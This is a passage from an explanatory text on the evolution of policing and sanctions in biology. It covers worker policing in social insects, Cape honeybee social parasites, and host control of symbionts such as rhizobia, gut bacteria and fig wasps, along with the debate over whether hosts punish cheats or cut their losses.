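where R is the average relatedness among workers. If the queen has mated once, R is 0.75 and 14% of workers should lay. If she has mated with ten males, R is 0.3 and 54% should lay.

Honeybee colonies that have lost their queen show roughly what happens without policing. They stop policing and raise a last batch of males before they die out, and about 40% of their workers lay eggs, compared with 0.01 to 0.1% in colonies with a queen. The comparison isn't perfect, because a colony without a queen also has no new queen-laid eggs to raise and no long-term future to protect, which would make laying more attractive even with policing.

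*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared ten species, the honeybee and nine wasps. In species where policing killed a larger share of worker-laid eggs, a smaller share of workers laid eggs.

The same data separate the effect of policing from that of relatedness. In colonies without a queen, fewer workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, as expected if relatedness encourages restraint. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in the species with closer relatives. The most likely explanation is that close relatives police each other less effectively, and that this outweighs their greater natural restraint.

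A correlation across ten species can't rule out other explanations. For example, workers may catch a larger share of eggs when there are fewer to find, so some of the correlation could arise because fewer eggs make policing more effective. But the reversal between colonies with and without a queen would be hard to explain if policing had no effect.

Honeybee workers also control which larvae become queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers similarly calculate that about 56% of female honeybee larvae would develop into queens if they could choose. Only about 0.01% do, because workers decide how much food each larva gets and raise queens in larger cells. In the stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical closed cells, so workers can't control larvae's development through food. Up to 20% of females become queens, which matches the prediction for colonies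 whose queen mates once. The workers soon kill the surplus queens, but the colony has already lost the workers those females could have become.

### Frank's model of policing

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, asked when policing should evolve in groups of any kind. In Frank (1995), *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, the starting point is a group whose members compete for a shared resource. If one member competes with intensity z and the group's average is Z, that member gets a share z/Z of what the group produces. Competition also wastes resources, so the group produces only 1 − Z. The member's fitness is

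w = (z/Z) × (1 − Z)

Relatives tend to compete about equally hard. In the model, when one member's z (how hard it competes) rises by some amount, the group average rises by r times that amount, where r is relatedness. No small change in z increases fitness when z = 1 − r. Clones, with r = 1, don't compete at all. At r = 0.75, competition destroys a quarter of what the group could have produced, and at r = 0.3 it destroys 70%.

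Frank then let members also invest in suppressing competition within the group. In an interview for Reflections on Papers Past, *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019), he said that restraint evolves and is sufficient when relatedness is high, and that as relatedness falls, natural selection increasingly favours members that suppress their neighbours' competition. Frank (1996) called it surprising that policing spreads more readily when relatedness is low. The arithmetic above helps explain this, since a group of close relatives has little waste for policing to prevent.

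A member of such a group may invest heavily in both competing and policing, much as a honeybee worker can gain both by laying eggs and by eating those of others. The model is general enough that *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) could extend the idea to every level of life, from genes to partnerships between species.

In Frank's model, policing benefits groups by reducing waste. In the honeybee calculation, however, policing benefits a worker because the colony raises her brothers instead of her nephews, even if it raises no more males in total. Biologists have disagreed about how much each benefit contributes to policing in real insects.

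### Relatedness or efficiency?

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, analyzed genetic data from 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. They found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons, after accounting for the evolutionary relationships among the species. If relatedness were the main reason for policing, workers' sons should be common in species whose queens mate once and rare in species whose queens mate many times. The trend ran slightly opposite to this prediction.

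In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. If relatedness were all that mattered, they should have let each other reproduce, yet in 30 of these species workers produced fewer than 10% of the males. The European hornet is a clear exception to the theory. Its queens usually mate once, but its workers still police each other and all the males are the queen's sons.

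Hammond and Keller argue that policing also makes a colony more efficient. Workers that lay eggs spend time laying and fighting for dominance when they could be finding food. They may also produce more male eggs than the colony can raise, or replace some of the queen's female eggs with their own male ones. These losses don't have to be large for natural selection to favor policing, and they can lead selection to favor it at any level of relatedness.

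Wenseleers and Ratnieks answered in 2006 with a larger analysis of 109 species. Among the species studied for policing, workers policed each other in all 7 where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of the 34 where they were not. In the 90 species with parentage data, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. Both results held after the analysis accounted for shared ancestry among the species.

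Relatedness therefore probably matters, but an average of 14% is still low for species in which workers would rather raise each other's sons than the queen's. This is partly because the queen polices the workers herself in most of these species, which she can do when the colony is small. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that much of the variation remains unexplained and that efficiency may account for some of it. Hammond and Keller allow that relatedness may act together with the harm that worker reproduction does to the colony.

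Some egg-eating may not have evolved as policing. In the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, workers are very unlikely to lay eggs while a fertile queen is present, so there would be almost no worker-laid eggs to police. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that these ants may destroy any egg that seems unfamiliar. Researchers have also proposed that honeybee workers are only clearing out dead eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reply that honeybees don't treat dead queen-laid eggs this way, and that most worker-laid eggs are viable.

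The Cape honeybee of South Africa allows a more direct test of efficiency. Its workers can lay female eggs without mating, and the daughters are almost clones of their mothers. A worker is then as closely related to another worker's daughter as to one of the queen's, so she gains nothing through relatedness by replacing one with the other. Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002), in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, tested three colonies and reported one that didn't police. But Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks, in *Cape honeybees, Apis mellifera capensis, police worker-laid eggs*, found that Cape bees did police. Efficiency is the obvious explanation, although the bees may also have kept a habit that evolved in ancestors whose workers laid only male eggs.

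### The Cape bees that escape policing

Natural selection favors workers that can evade policing. Workers of the dwarf honeybee *Apis florea* enter unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and lay eggs there, because those colonies have stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their queen, who would otherwise eat their eggs. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker-sized cells develop into miniature queens. These make up 86% of the queens that colonies raise but only 22% of those that head colonies, which limits the benefit of escaping control this way.

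Cape honeybees have escaped control far more successfully. In 1990, beekeepers moved some of them from southern to northern South Africa, into the range of another subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. Cape workers entered the local colonies and began to reproduce there. In *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002) found that the invaders succeed because they develop working ovaries even when the host colony has a queen, and because the host's workers fail to remove their eggs.

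The invaders' eggs may escape policing because they chemically resemble a queen's. Host workers can police eggs without knowing who laid them, as long as they can tell queen-laid eggs from worker-laid ones, so an egg with the right chemistry could get past them. The invaders themselves often come to produce a queen-like mixture of scents.

Cape workers' eggs produce more females that can lay eggs. These parasites don't forage, and the host queen eventually disappears. The colony shrinks until it dies, but some of the parasites leave and invade other colonies, as *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* describes. A colony's death therefore does the parasites little harm as long as they can reach another one.

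All the parasitic workers in the north belong to a clone descended from a single worker. According to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (2019), their invasions have destroyed thousands of colonies a year, and the clone has spread across about 275,000 square kilometres. Its members are closely related to one another but not to their hosts, so relatedness gives them no reason to spare the hosts.

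Martin and colleagues describe this as a society "unable to control the selfish actions of its members". But the parasites came from another subspecies, so the case doesn't show that policing breaks down easily among a queen's own daughters. In the Cape bees' home range, workers rarely reproduce while their colony has a queen.

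## Under what conditions do sanctions keep cooperation stable?

Cape honeybees spread through northern South Africa because workers in the host colonies failed to remove the Cape bees' eggs. A control doesn't have to catch every cheat, though, and the number it must catch depends on how much a cheat gains and how much the host takes away.

Suppose cheating raises a symbiont's growth by a share c. The host detects the cheat with probability d and then cuts its growth by a share s. If an honest symbiont grows at a rate of 1, cheating fails on average when

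(1 + c)(1 − ds) < 1

If cheating makes a symbiont grow 20% faster (c = 0.2) and the host halves the growth of the cheats it catches (s = 0.5), roughly the effect that Kiers and colleagues measured in soybeans, then cheats grow more slowly than cooperators when 1.2(1 − 0.5d) < 1. The host therefore needs to catch just over a third of cheats (d > 1/3) to make cheating unprofitable.

The same condition can be written as ds > c/(1 + c). A host can therefore make up for poor detection with a harsher sanction, up to a point:

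| Extra growth from cheating | Detection needed if the sanction halves growth | Detection needed if the sanction stops all growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Above 10% | Above 5% |
| 20% | Above 33% | Above 17% |
| 50% | Above 67% | Above 33% |
| 100% | Impossible | Above 50% |

Yuccas and fig trees that drop a fruit belong in the right-hand column, since every larva inside dies.

A host that sometimes punishes honest symbionts by mistake has to catch more cheats to keep cooperation stable. In the first example, if the host punishes one honest symbiont in ten, honest growth falls to 0.95, and the host has to catch 42% of cheats instead of 33%.

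Symbionts can also cheat a little. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* that sanctions must respond to small differences if a slightly worse partner can gain by diverting resources to its own reproduction. An expected penalty of 2% is enough to deter a symbiont that gains 2% this way, but the host has to detect a small shortfall in service.

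The inequality treats c, d and s as fixed, but in nature all three can evolve, and most of the theory concerns what happens when they do.

### Why feedback through the plant is too weak

West, Kiers and colleagues (2002), in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, restate their earlier argument that rhizobia are likely to evolve appreciable nitrogen fixation only in response to sanctions. A legume that receives more nitrogen grows better and can feed its bacteria better, but they argue that this partner fidelity feedback doesn't make sanctions unnecessary.

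Foster and Kokko (2006), in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*, explain that feedback favours a helpful symbiont only if much of the benefit returns to that symbiont or its relatives. The symbionts on a host must therefore be closely related and stay long enough to receive the benefit. In the invented ten-nodule plant, one strain had to hold more than two thirds of the nodules for feedback to favour helping.

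Sanctions make each nodule's food depend on its own output, so a strain with one nodule in ten gains as much per nodule from fixing nitrogen as a strain with nine.

But this only moves the problem to the plant, which has to spend resources detecting and punishing bad nodules. If the only benefit were better bacteria in next year's soil, neighbouring plants that hadn't spent them would benefit too. West and colleagues therefore modelled whether natural selection would favour a plant that gives more to the nodules fixing more nitrogen, or keeps them alive longer. They found that it would, because the plant that imposes the sanction benefits directly.

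The invented plant has 130 units of sugar for ten nodules, five of which fix nitrogen. Suppose a working nodule returns 0.3 units of nitrogen for each unit of sugar and an idle one returns none. If the plant feeds all ten equally, the working nodules get 65 units of sugar and return 19.5 units of nitrogen. If it moves 5 units of sugar from each idle nodule to a working one, they return 27. The plant gets the extra 7.5 units during its own life, so sanctions benefit it as long as detecting the idle nodules uses less than that.

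In the model Foster and Kokko describe, discrimination can benefit the plant even if it reduces the total number of bacteria on it, provided that the harm to the plant and its symbionts is small enough and the symbionts differ enough in quality.

### Several partners in one module

The discussion so far has assumed that each nodule holds one strain. When several symbionts share a module, such as a nodule, a cheat can live on rewards that its neighbours have earned, as in the mixed pea nodules. *Host discrimination in modular mutualisms* (Steidinger and Bever, 2016) modelled populations of good partners and exploiters on hosts whose modules held different numbers of colonists. When modules held more colonists, hosts had to favour the more beneficial modules more strongly to sustain the same population of good partners.

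The more symbionts share a module, the larger the bonus the host must offer to make service worthwhile. Suppose providing the service reduces a symbiont's growth by 4 units, and the host gives every symbiont in a module a bonus proportional to the share of occupants that provide it. A symbiont living alone gets the full bonus if it provides the service and nothing if it doesn't, so the full bonus must be worth more than 4 units of growth. If two symbionts share the module, each one's service affects only half of the bonus, so the full bonus must be worth more than 8 units. With five occupants, it must be worth more than 20.

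Steidinger and Bever also found that good partners and cheats could coexist on hosts with mixed modules, but only if the reward levelled off as the number of good partners in a module rose. As a simple example, suppose the host gives a full bonus of 10 to each symbiont in any module with at least one good partner. If each module has two occupants, a good partner always ends up with 10 − 4 = 6, while a cheat gets 10 if its neighbour is a good partner and nothing otherwise. Cheats therefore do worse on average when good partners make up less than 60% of the population, and better when they make up more, so the population settles at 60% good partners.

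When Steidinger and Bever put published fig-wasp data into their model, it gave roughly the proportion of non-pollinating wasps found in the field. They offered this as an illustration. Other explanations could produce a similar proportion, so the match supports the model only modestly.

### Many symbiont generations in one host

A human can live with descendants of the same gut bacteria for decades. Even if the bacteria divided only once a day, they would go through more than 10,000 generations in 30 years. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* (Sharp and Foster, 2022) models how this affects cooperation in microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live on or in hosts.

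In the model, hosts and symbionts can each invest in helping the other. Hosts can also invest in control, which favours the more cooperative symbionts. Between host generations, the symbiont's fitness has this form:

symbiont fitness = (1 − its investment in the host) + (what the host provides × feedback from the host's health × effect of host control)

The symbiont pays for its investment itself. Whether it recovers the cost depends on the second part, which several conditions affect.

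One factor is relatedness among the symbionts in a host, which is 1 if the host carries a single strain and 0.1 if it carries ten equally common ones. As in the legume, the lower the relatedness, the more of the benefit from a helpful strain goes to its competitors.

A high ratio of benefit to cost can compensate for low relatedness, but Sharp and Foster doubt that cooperation by gut bacteria usually has such a high ratio. The gut contains many species in many niches, so any single strain is fairly rare and can do only a little for the host.

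The number of symbiont generations per host generation matters even more. Each extra generation adds a round of competition inside the host, where a strain that spends resources on the host grows more slowly than one that doesn't. Small differences add up quickly. As an invented example, suppose half the bacteria in a host are cooperators, and that in each generation they grow 1% more slowly than the rest without control and 1% faster with it.

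| Symbiont generations in one host | Cooperators without control | Cooperators with control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 27% | 73% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Sharp and Foster found the same reversal in their simulations. When hosts had no control over their symbionts, more symbiont generations destroyed cooperation across a wide range of relatedness and of benefits and costs, but when hosts had control, more generations widened the range in which cooperation was stable. Hosts with control select among their symbionts in every symbiont generation, so even weak control can have a large effect over a long host life.

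In a long-lived host, high relatedness among the symbionts at the start doesn't keep cooperation stable for long. Sharp and Foster's model assumes that mutation and new arrivals keep supplying different strains, even if a single strain colonised the host. With values based on the human gut, where estimates of relatedness are fairly high, cooperation in the model still collapsed without host control and survived with it.

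Hosts evolved control at every level of relatedness if symbionts had many generations per host, but only at fairly low relatedness if symbionts had few. The second result is similar to Frank's model, where policing also evolves when relatedness is fairly low.

Some mutualisms may not need sanctions. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* models partners that can't live without each other, where the host has no influence over which symbionts win inside it. Selection among hosts can still push the symbionts towards cooperation, because a symbiont lineage that ruins its hosts dies with them. Sharp and Foster's conclusion, by contrast, applies to diverse communities that compete for many generations inside one host.

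Control also cannot start a partnership from nothing. In Sharp and Foster's model, as in Foster and Kokko's, cooperation evolves only if host and symbiont both already cooperate to some degree, because neither gains by helping a partner that gives nothing back.

### Keeping the trait and dropping the service

A host can't always measure a service directly. It may respond to something that usually goes with the service, such as a molecule on the symbiont's surface. Sharp and Foster extended their model to let symbionts separate the two:

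service = γ × the trait the host checks

The trait predicts the service perfectly when γ is 1 and not at all when γ is 0. Suppose two strains both score 0.8 on the trait, but γ is 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The first provides 0.8 units of service and the second only 0.08. The host treats them alike, even though the second avoids most of the burden of providing the service.

In Sharp and Foster's model, γ links the trait that hosts check to the service that symbionts provide. When they held γ at 1, cooperation and control both evolved quickly. When they let γ evolve, symbionts kept the trait but provided less service. Control no longer favored the better symbionts, so hosts stopped investing in it and cooperation collapsed on both sides. Cooperation returned when Sharp and Foster restored the link.

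A harsher sanction wouldn't have helped. A symbiont that cheats and still passes the check reduces d to zero in the inequality at the start of this section, so the size of s makes no difference.

Some of the insects described earlier seem to escape sanctions by avoiding or mimicking the cue their host responds to. Yuccas respond to wounded ovules, but *Tegeticula cassandra* lays many eggs without wounding ovules. Honeybee workers respond to an egg's chemistry, and the eggs of the parasitic Cape workers may pass as a queen's.

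A legume is safer if it responds to the nitrogen it receives, because a bacterial strain can't deliver nitrogen without fixing it. But biologists can't say how hard the legume would be to fool until they know how it gauges a nodule's output.

### A test on bacterial tails

Sharp and Foster looked for signs of host control in bacterial genomes. They needed a trait that was easy to identify from genes, affected the host and faced strong control. They chose flagella, the whip-like tails that many bacteria use to swim.

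Swimming helps bacteria stay in an animal's gut, but it also helps them reach and breach the gut lining, which can cause inflammation. Animals' immune systems respond strongly to flagellin, the main protein in the tails bacteria use to swim. Vertebrates detect it with a dedicated receptor, TLR5. Mice without this receptor have more detectable flagellin in their guts. When researchers made mice produce antibodies against flagellin, flagellin levels fell and fewer microbes pressed up against the gut lining.

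If such control has shaped evolution, bacteria that live in animals should have lost their flagella more often than other bacteria. Sharp and Foster compared 1,262 host-associated strains with 2,571 environmental ones, using a family tree to estimate how often each group had lost flagella. The rate was higher in the host-associated strains.

A log Bayes factor compares how well two models explain the data. A value above 2 counts as significant evidence, and above 10 as very strong. For the difference in loss rates, the log Bayes factor was above 2 in the first dataset and 15 in a newer one with 13,757 kinds of bacteria. In the newer data, flagella also disappeared faster in vertebrates' bacteria than in invertebrates' (log Bayes factor 6.1).

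This last result fits the model but can't show which part of the model is right. Vertebrates have TLR5 and an adaptive immune system, and they also tend to live longer, which gives their bacteria more generations per host. Both differences should speed up the loss.

Another explanation for the overall pattern is that bacteria in animals have less use for swimming. Sharp and Foster counter that, in experiments, flagella help bacteria compete and persist in the gut. That is a good reply for the species tested, but thousands of other species may live differently.

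Losing flagella also makes bacteria less harmful, but doing less harm is not quite the same as providing a service. Sharp and Foster therefore ran a second test, on butyrate, a fatty acid that gut bacteria make and colon cells use as food. Bacteria living in vertebrates had lost the genes for one way of making butyrate less often than other bacteria had, and the result was similar for mammals alone. However, only bacteria that live without oxygen make butyrate, and the gut's low oxygen would favour them anyway. Sharp and Foster count the host's part in keeping oxygen low as a form of control. This makes it hard to separate control that targets butyrate from the general effect of living in a gut.

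*The role of animal hosts in shaping gut microbiome variation*, a review, supports the idea that hosts can tie a microbe's fitness to how much it benefits them. It also attributes a large role to chance, environmental change and interactions among the microbes.

### Can bacteria hide their tails?

Sharp and Foster also used flagella to look for an escape that is a risk in their model, in which a bacterium could keep its flagellum but alter the part that TLR5 recognises. They examined flagellin genes from 12 species found in the human gut, half of them major pathogens.

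TLR5 should recognise 11 of the 12 species. Four positions in the tail protein are especially important for binding. Across 1,535 strains of these 11 species, Sharp and Foster found only one departure from the usual sequences, in a strain of *E. coli*. The same region of the protein holds the tail together, and most changes to it interfere with swimming, so bacteria can't easily change it to escape recognition.

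The remaining species, the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, does escape. It differs at three of the four positions and can still swim only because it has built up other mutations that repair the damage. Escape therefore takes several changes that work together.

Bacteria can also evade TLR5 in other ways. Some turn off their flagella genes inside the host, which may suit the host if they also stop swimming into its tissues. Others cover their flagella with sugars or fats, or release enzymes that break down loose flagellin. Sharp and Foster's sequence comparison wouldn't detect these methods, so it shows only that bacteria have little room to evade TLR5 by changing flagellin's sequence.

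### When sanctions work too well

A host that successfully favours good partners ends up with few bad ones. It then gains little by continuing to check.

Suppose the invented plant uses 0.6 units of nitrogen to detect idle nodules. It gains 1.5 units for each idle nodule whose sugar it redirects, so checking gives a net gain only if plants have more than 0.4 idle nodules on average, or 4% of their ten. Once sanctions push the idle strains below 4%, plants that don't check do better and spread, which lets the idle strains spread too.

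Foster and Kokko studied this problem with a model in which the host's cooperation, the host's choosiness and the symbiont's cooperation evolve together. Their "choice" includes sanctions, since it covers any response that directs more help to better symbionts. The relative advantage that choice gives cooperative symbionts grows exponentially with choosiness. At a choosiness of 1, a fully cooperative symbiont gains 2.7 times as much from the host's choice as a wholly uncooperative one. At 3, the maximum in the model, it gains 20 times as much.

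When the symbionts differed enough at the start and choosing among them was a small enough burden on hosts, choice and cooperation both increased. But choice then removed most of the differences between symbionts, which gave an advantage to hosts that no longer chose. Choice declined, followed by the symbionts' cooperation and finally the hosts'.

Whether this happened depended on how many less cooperative symbionts entered the population each generation. In one set of simulations that ran for 2,000 generations, Foster and Kokko changed only the source and rate of these newcomers:

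| New variation among symbionts in each generation | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 arrives from outside | Cooperation rises, then collapses |
| 1 in 10,000 arrives from outside | Cooperation rises and falls in cycles |
| 1 in 100 arrives from outside | Cooperation is stable |
| Almost none arrive, but 10% mutate to be slightly less cooperative | Cooperation is stable |

Small losses of host fitness caused the collapse. In the first case, choice never reduced hosts' fitness by more than 5%, and the reduction was less than 2% when the symbionts' cooperation disappeared. Nobody had measured how much choice reduces fitness in nature well enough to say whether real hosts face the same danger.

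Biologists had met a similar puzzle in mating. If females always choose the males with the best genes, the males should become so alike that choosing is no longer worth the trouble. Foster and Kokko think the problem is less severe in mutualisms, because a good symbiont gives its host a direct benefit, such as nutrients, rather than genes. A host can gain by favouring a symbiont that works well for any reason, including good local conditions, so differences that symbionts don't inherit also help keep choice worthwhile.

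Bad partners probably keep arriving in many mutualisms. For example, new mutations stop some rhizobia from fixing nitrogen. A plant can benefit from checking for such strains even if they gain nothing from the defect.

Parasites and pathogens from outside can also maintain selection for control. Ants that farm fungus spend time and energy tending their own strain, and a specialist parasite can destroy a badly tended garden. Sharp and Foster modeled 10,000 hosts and 10 million microbes, and found that including a few dangerous pathogens among the microbes strengthened selection for control. Without any newcomers, control could collapse in their model too.

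### When control costs too much

A host may not evolve control over its partners, even when many of them are poor, if the machinery for control lowers its fitness too much. Dean, Minter and colleagues (2015), in *Host control and nutrient trading in a photosynthetic symbiosis*, modelled this in *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism that keeps green algae inside it. The algae supply carbon from photosynthesis, and the host supplies nitrogen from the bacteria it eats.

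The best number of algae for the host depends on the light. In dim light the algae take more from the host than they give back. In bright light each one produces more carbon, so the host needs fewer of them and can keep the nitrogen that the extra ones would have used. In the model, the number of algae keeps rising with the light unless the host controls it. A host with control takes in or removes algae to stay near the best number.

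Dean and colleagues then let the strength of control evolve and made each alga more expensive to keep as control increased. They tried four levels of cost, with three kinds of result:

- At a low cost, hosts evolved a moderate level of control.
- At a higher cost, a little control was worse than none, although a larger amount could still pay. Hosts without control couldn't reach that larger amount in small steps, only by a big mutation.
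- At the highest cost, hosts evolved no control.

Given the middle result, a host may lack control either because control wouldn't benefit it, or because control would benefit it but its ancestors never got past the stage where control brought no benefit.

In experiments on the real organism, the number of algae peaked in fairly dim light and then fell as the light increased, as the model predicts for a host with strong control. Dean and colleagues took many of the model's values from earlier measurements, but they had to assume how much of a burden control places on the host. All the algae in the model are equally good partners, and the host limits their number rather than punishing worse ones, so the result applies to sanctions only through the general point about the burden of control.

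Controlling partners can also damage the host. Sharp and Foster report that 5 to 10% of people carry a mutation that disables the immune receptor TLR5. Losing the receptor is associated with greater susceptibility to infection but less autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Control may also compete with other defences. In *Managing Friends and Foes*, peas attacked by aphids no longer held back the non-fixing strain within mixed nodules.

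A host gains more from managing its partners if its descendants inherit the results. In *Models of microbiome evolution incorporating host resource provisioning*, Xiao, Li and Rodrigo (2025) simulated hosts that used resources to manage their microbes. This behavior evolved when parents passed a high percentage of their microbes to their offspring. Legumes don't pass their rhizobia to their offspring, so their sanctions have to benefit the plant within its own lifetime.

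### The conditions

Taken together, the models suggest that sanctions can keep cooperation stable under these conditions:

- Both partners already give each other something, and the symbionts differ in how much they give.
- The expected penalty outweighs the gain from cheating, or ds > c/(1 + c) in the simplest case.
- The penalty falls mainly on the cheat. If several symbionts share a module, the host has to favour good modules more strongly.
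- The symbiont can't easily keep the trait that the host checks while dropping the service.
- The host that imposes the sanction, or its offspring, gains more from it than detection and punishment cost.
- Mutation or immigration keeps supplying poor partners, so that a costly control remains worth having.
- Where symbionts compete for many generations inside one host, control continues throughout that time.

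## Are hosts punishing cheats or cutting their losses?

A pea plant that starves a nodule can send the sugar to a better one, and a yucca that drops a badly damaged flower can ripen a different fruit. Both responses harm the symbionts inside. Biologists disagree about whether hosts evolved these responses to deal with cheats or merely to stop wasting resources.

If hosts are punishing cheats, they should act against them even when this leaves the host worse off in the short term. If hosts are only cutting their losses, they should tolerate a cheat that is still worth feeding and abandon an honest partner that isn't worth feeding.

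### Threats and feedback

The best-known argument that hosts are cutting their losses is in *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, 2010), which treats the host as an employer and the symbiont as its employee. Employers can't watch everything their employees do, so they have to set pay so that working is worthwhile.

An employer might threaten to punish slackers, even at some expense to itself, or it might tie pay to how well the business does, so that slackers lose out without any threat. Weyl and colleagues call the biological version of the threat "host sanctions", meaning punishment that hosts evolved to use on cheats even though it also harms the host. They call the other mechanism "partner fidelity feedback".

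These labels can mislead because both mechanisms can produce sanctions, if a sanction is any host response that lowers the fitness of a partner giving poor service. Feedback here covers both the harm a symbiont suffers when its whole host weakens and a plant's ordinary reaction to a part that is doing badly. In Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010), Frederickson compares a cheating symbiont to infertile soil and a helpful one to a patch of sunlight. A plant that invests less in unproductive parts could starve a bad nodule without having evolved any special response to bacteria.

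Costly punishment raises what game theorists call a commitment problem. Suppose an employer loses 5 units when an employee cheats, and would lose another 3 by punishing the employee, without recovering any of the 5. If the employee were certain of being punished, they wouldn't cheat, and the employer would lose nothing. But once the employee has cheated, the employer saves 3 units by not punishing them. The threat is therefore believable only if something binds the employer to carry it out. People often use contracts for this, but other organisms can't, so the terms of their trade have to be stable without contracts, as Hammerstein and Noë point out.

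An inherited response can commit a plant to punishing, because the plant can't decide to skip it. But it's harder to explain how that response would evolve, because neighbours that don't punish also benefit from any improvement in the soil's bacteria. Weyl and colleagues modelled hosts and symbionts evolving together and found that punishment that lowers the host's own fitness was unlikely to arise where it didn't already exist.

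Cutting losses needs no commitment, because the host benefits straight away. West and colleagues model this kind of response, although they call it a sanction. In their model, plants gain by moving sugar to the nodules that fix more nitrogen.

### Nodules that close while still working

An invented example shows how the two explanations differ. Suppose a nodule uses sugar that would be worth 10 units elsewhere in the plant, and closing the nodule would use up 2. A plant that only cuts its losses closes the nodule if the nitrogen it supplies is worth less than 8, whereas a plant that punishes cheats closes it if its bacteria fix much less than they could, even if that nitrogen is worth more than 8.

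| Nodule | Value of its nitrogen | Plant that cuts losses | Plant that punishes cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes fully, poor soil | 20 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Fixes nothing, poor soil | 0 | Closes it | Closes it |
| Fixes 60% of what it could, poor soil | 12 | Keeps it | Closes it |
| Fixes fully, soil rich in nitrogen | 6 | Closes it | Keeps it |

A plant that punishes cheats and a plant that cuts its losses would both close a nodule that fixes no nitrogen. Experiments showing that bacteria do badly in such nodules, including the soybean experiments in argon, therefore can't distinguish punishment from cutting losses.

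Fertile soil gives a better test. Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Kiers et al*, stress that legumes shut down nodules when they can get enough nitrogen from the soil, even though the bacteria initially keep fixing it. These bacteria haven't cheated, but feeding them now wastes the plant's sugar. Chen and colleagues' protein measurements fit this, since heavily fertilised plants withdrew support from nitrogen-fixing bacteria in some of the same ways as from non-fixing ones.

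This is good evidence that legumes can close nodules to save resources. It is weaker evidence that they do nothing else, because a plant that closes nodules to save resources may also punish cheats. Weyl overstated the result when he told the Gazette, "We proved the host sanction theory wrong by trying to prove it right". Ruling out costly punishment would require showing that plants treat cheats no more harshly than their own interests require.

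Many plants stop supplying their shoots, flowers and roots, or drop them, after physical damage or when resources run short. A yucca that drops a flower full of wounded ovules may be doing the same, rather than responding specifically to moths.

An experiment on the ant-plant *Cordia nodosa* illustrates how a host can respond to damage without identifying a cheat. In *Selection for protection in an ant-plant mutualism*, Edwards, Hassall and colleagues (2006) cut leaves from shoots that ants were patrolling, to imitate damage by plant-eating insects. The growth of the ants' housing depends on the survival of the attached leaves, so the ants could lose housing even though the researchers had done the damage. The paper's subtitle calls this a host sanction, but one of its researchers, Douglas Yu, later joined Weyl in arguing for the feedback explanation, so part of the dispute is about the label.

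### What Kiers and colleagues answered

Kiers and colleagues replied in 2011 that hosts often have many symbionts at once, which the employment model seemed to leave out. Weyl and colleagues answered that the model still works if the host can respond to each symbiont separately, as it can when they occupy separate modules, such as flowers. They accepted that it works less well when symbionts share a module. For example, a yucca moth that does little damage can lose her eggs because a more destructive moth used the same flower, though she escapes this loss if she lays in a flower no such moth has used.

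Kiers and colleagues also described the host's response as an efficient way to distribute resources among partners of different quality, which harms poor partners as a side effect. Weyl and colleagues agreed and said this was exactly what they meant by partner fidelity feedback. On this point, the two groups use different names for the same behaviour.

They also disagreed about legume biology. Weyl and colleagues noted that the argon experiments assume a plant can't measure nitrogen gas directly. If it can, the soybeans might have been reacting to the altered air rather than to the bacteria's failure to fix nitrogen. Later pea experiments largely remove this worry, because they used mutant bacteria in ordinary air and the mutants' nodules still stayed small.

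Apart from the argument over names, two factual questions remain. Do hosts ever harm a poor partner when they would do better to keep feeding it? And did the hosts' responses evolve because of cheats?

The pea results fit loss-cutting better than punishment that leaves the host worse off, because peas starved an intermediate strain mainly when they had enough better nodules to replace it. A plant that punished any strain worse than the best should also have starved it when better nodules were few. Similarly, when researchers gave common beans nitrate, the nodules of a mediocre strain and a better one no longer differed in size.

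A decisive experiment would change a nodule's value to the plant without changing how its bacteria behave. Researchers could grow peas with the intermediate strain in bright and dim light, which changes how scarce sugar is, and with different amounts of soil nitrogen. They would also need to measure how many seeds the plants produced with and without a full supply to the intermediate nodules. If peas starved these nodules even when feeding them would have produced more seeds, the plants would be giving up seeds to punish the bacteria. The best way to make this comparison would be to switch off the plant's response, but nobody yet knows enough about how legumes gauge a nodule's output to do that reliably.

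Animals that meet the same partner repeatedly, unlike plants, can benefit from changing its behaviour. A male cleaner fish puts effort into chasing his female partner when she bites a client fish, but her better behaviour afterwards makes up for it. A plant that kills a moth's larvae gets no such benefit, because the moth can't learn from it.

### Did cheats cause sanctions to evolve?

In 2013, Frederickson reviewed the evidence on yuccas, figs and legumes and doubted that cheats had selected for sanctions in any of them, because cheats seemed too uncommon. Hosts may instead have adapted to partners that varied in quality for reasons other than cheating. Or the hosts' responses may have existed before the partnerships did, in which case cheating would have brought no benefit from the start.

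Cheats may be rare today because sanctions work, though, so their rarity doesn't show that they were also rare while the sanctions were evolving. Among the actively pollinated figs that Jandér and Herre studied, wasps without pollen were scarcest where the trees' sanctions were strongest.

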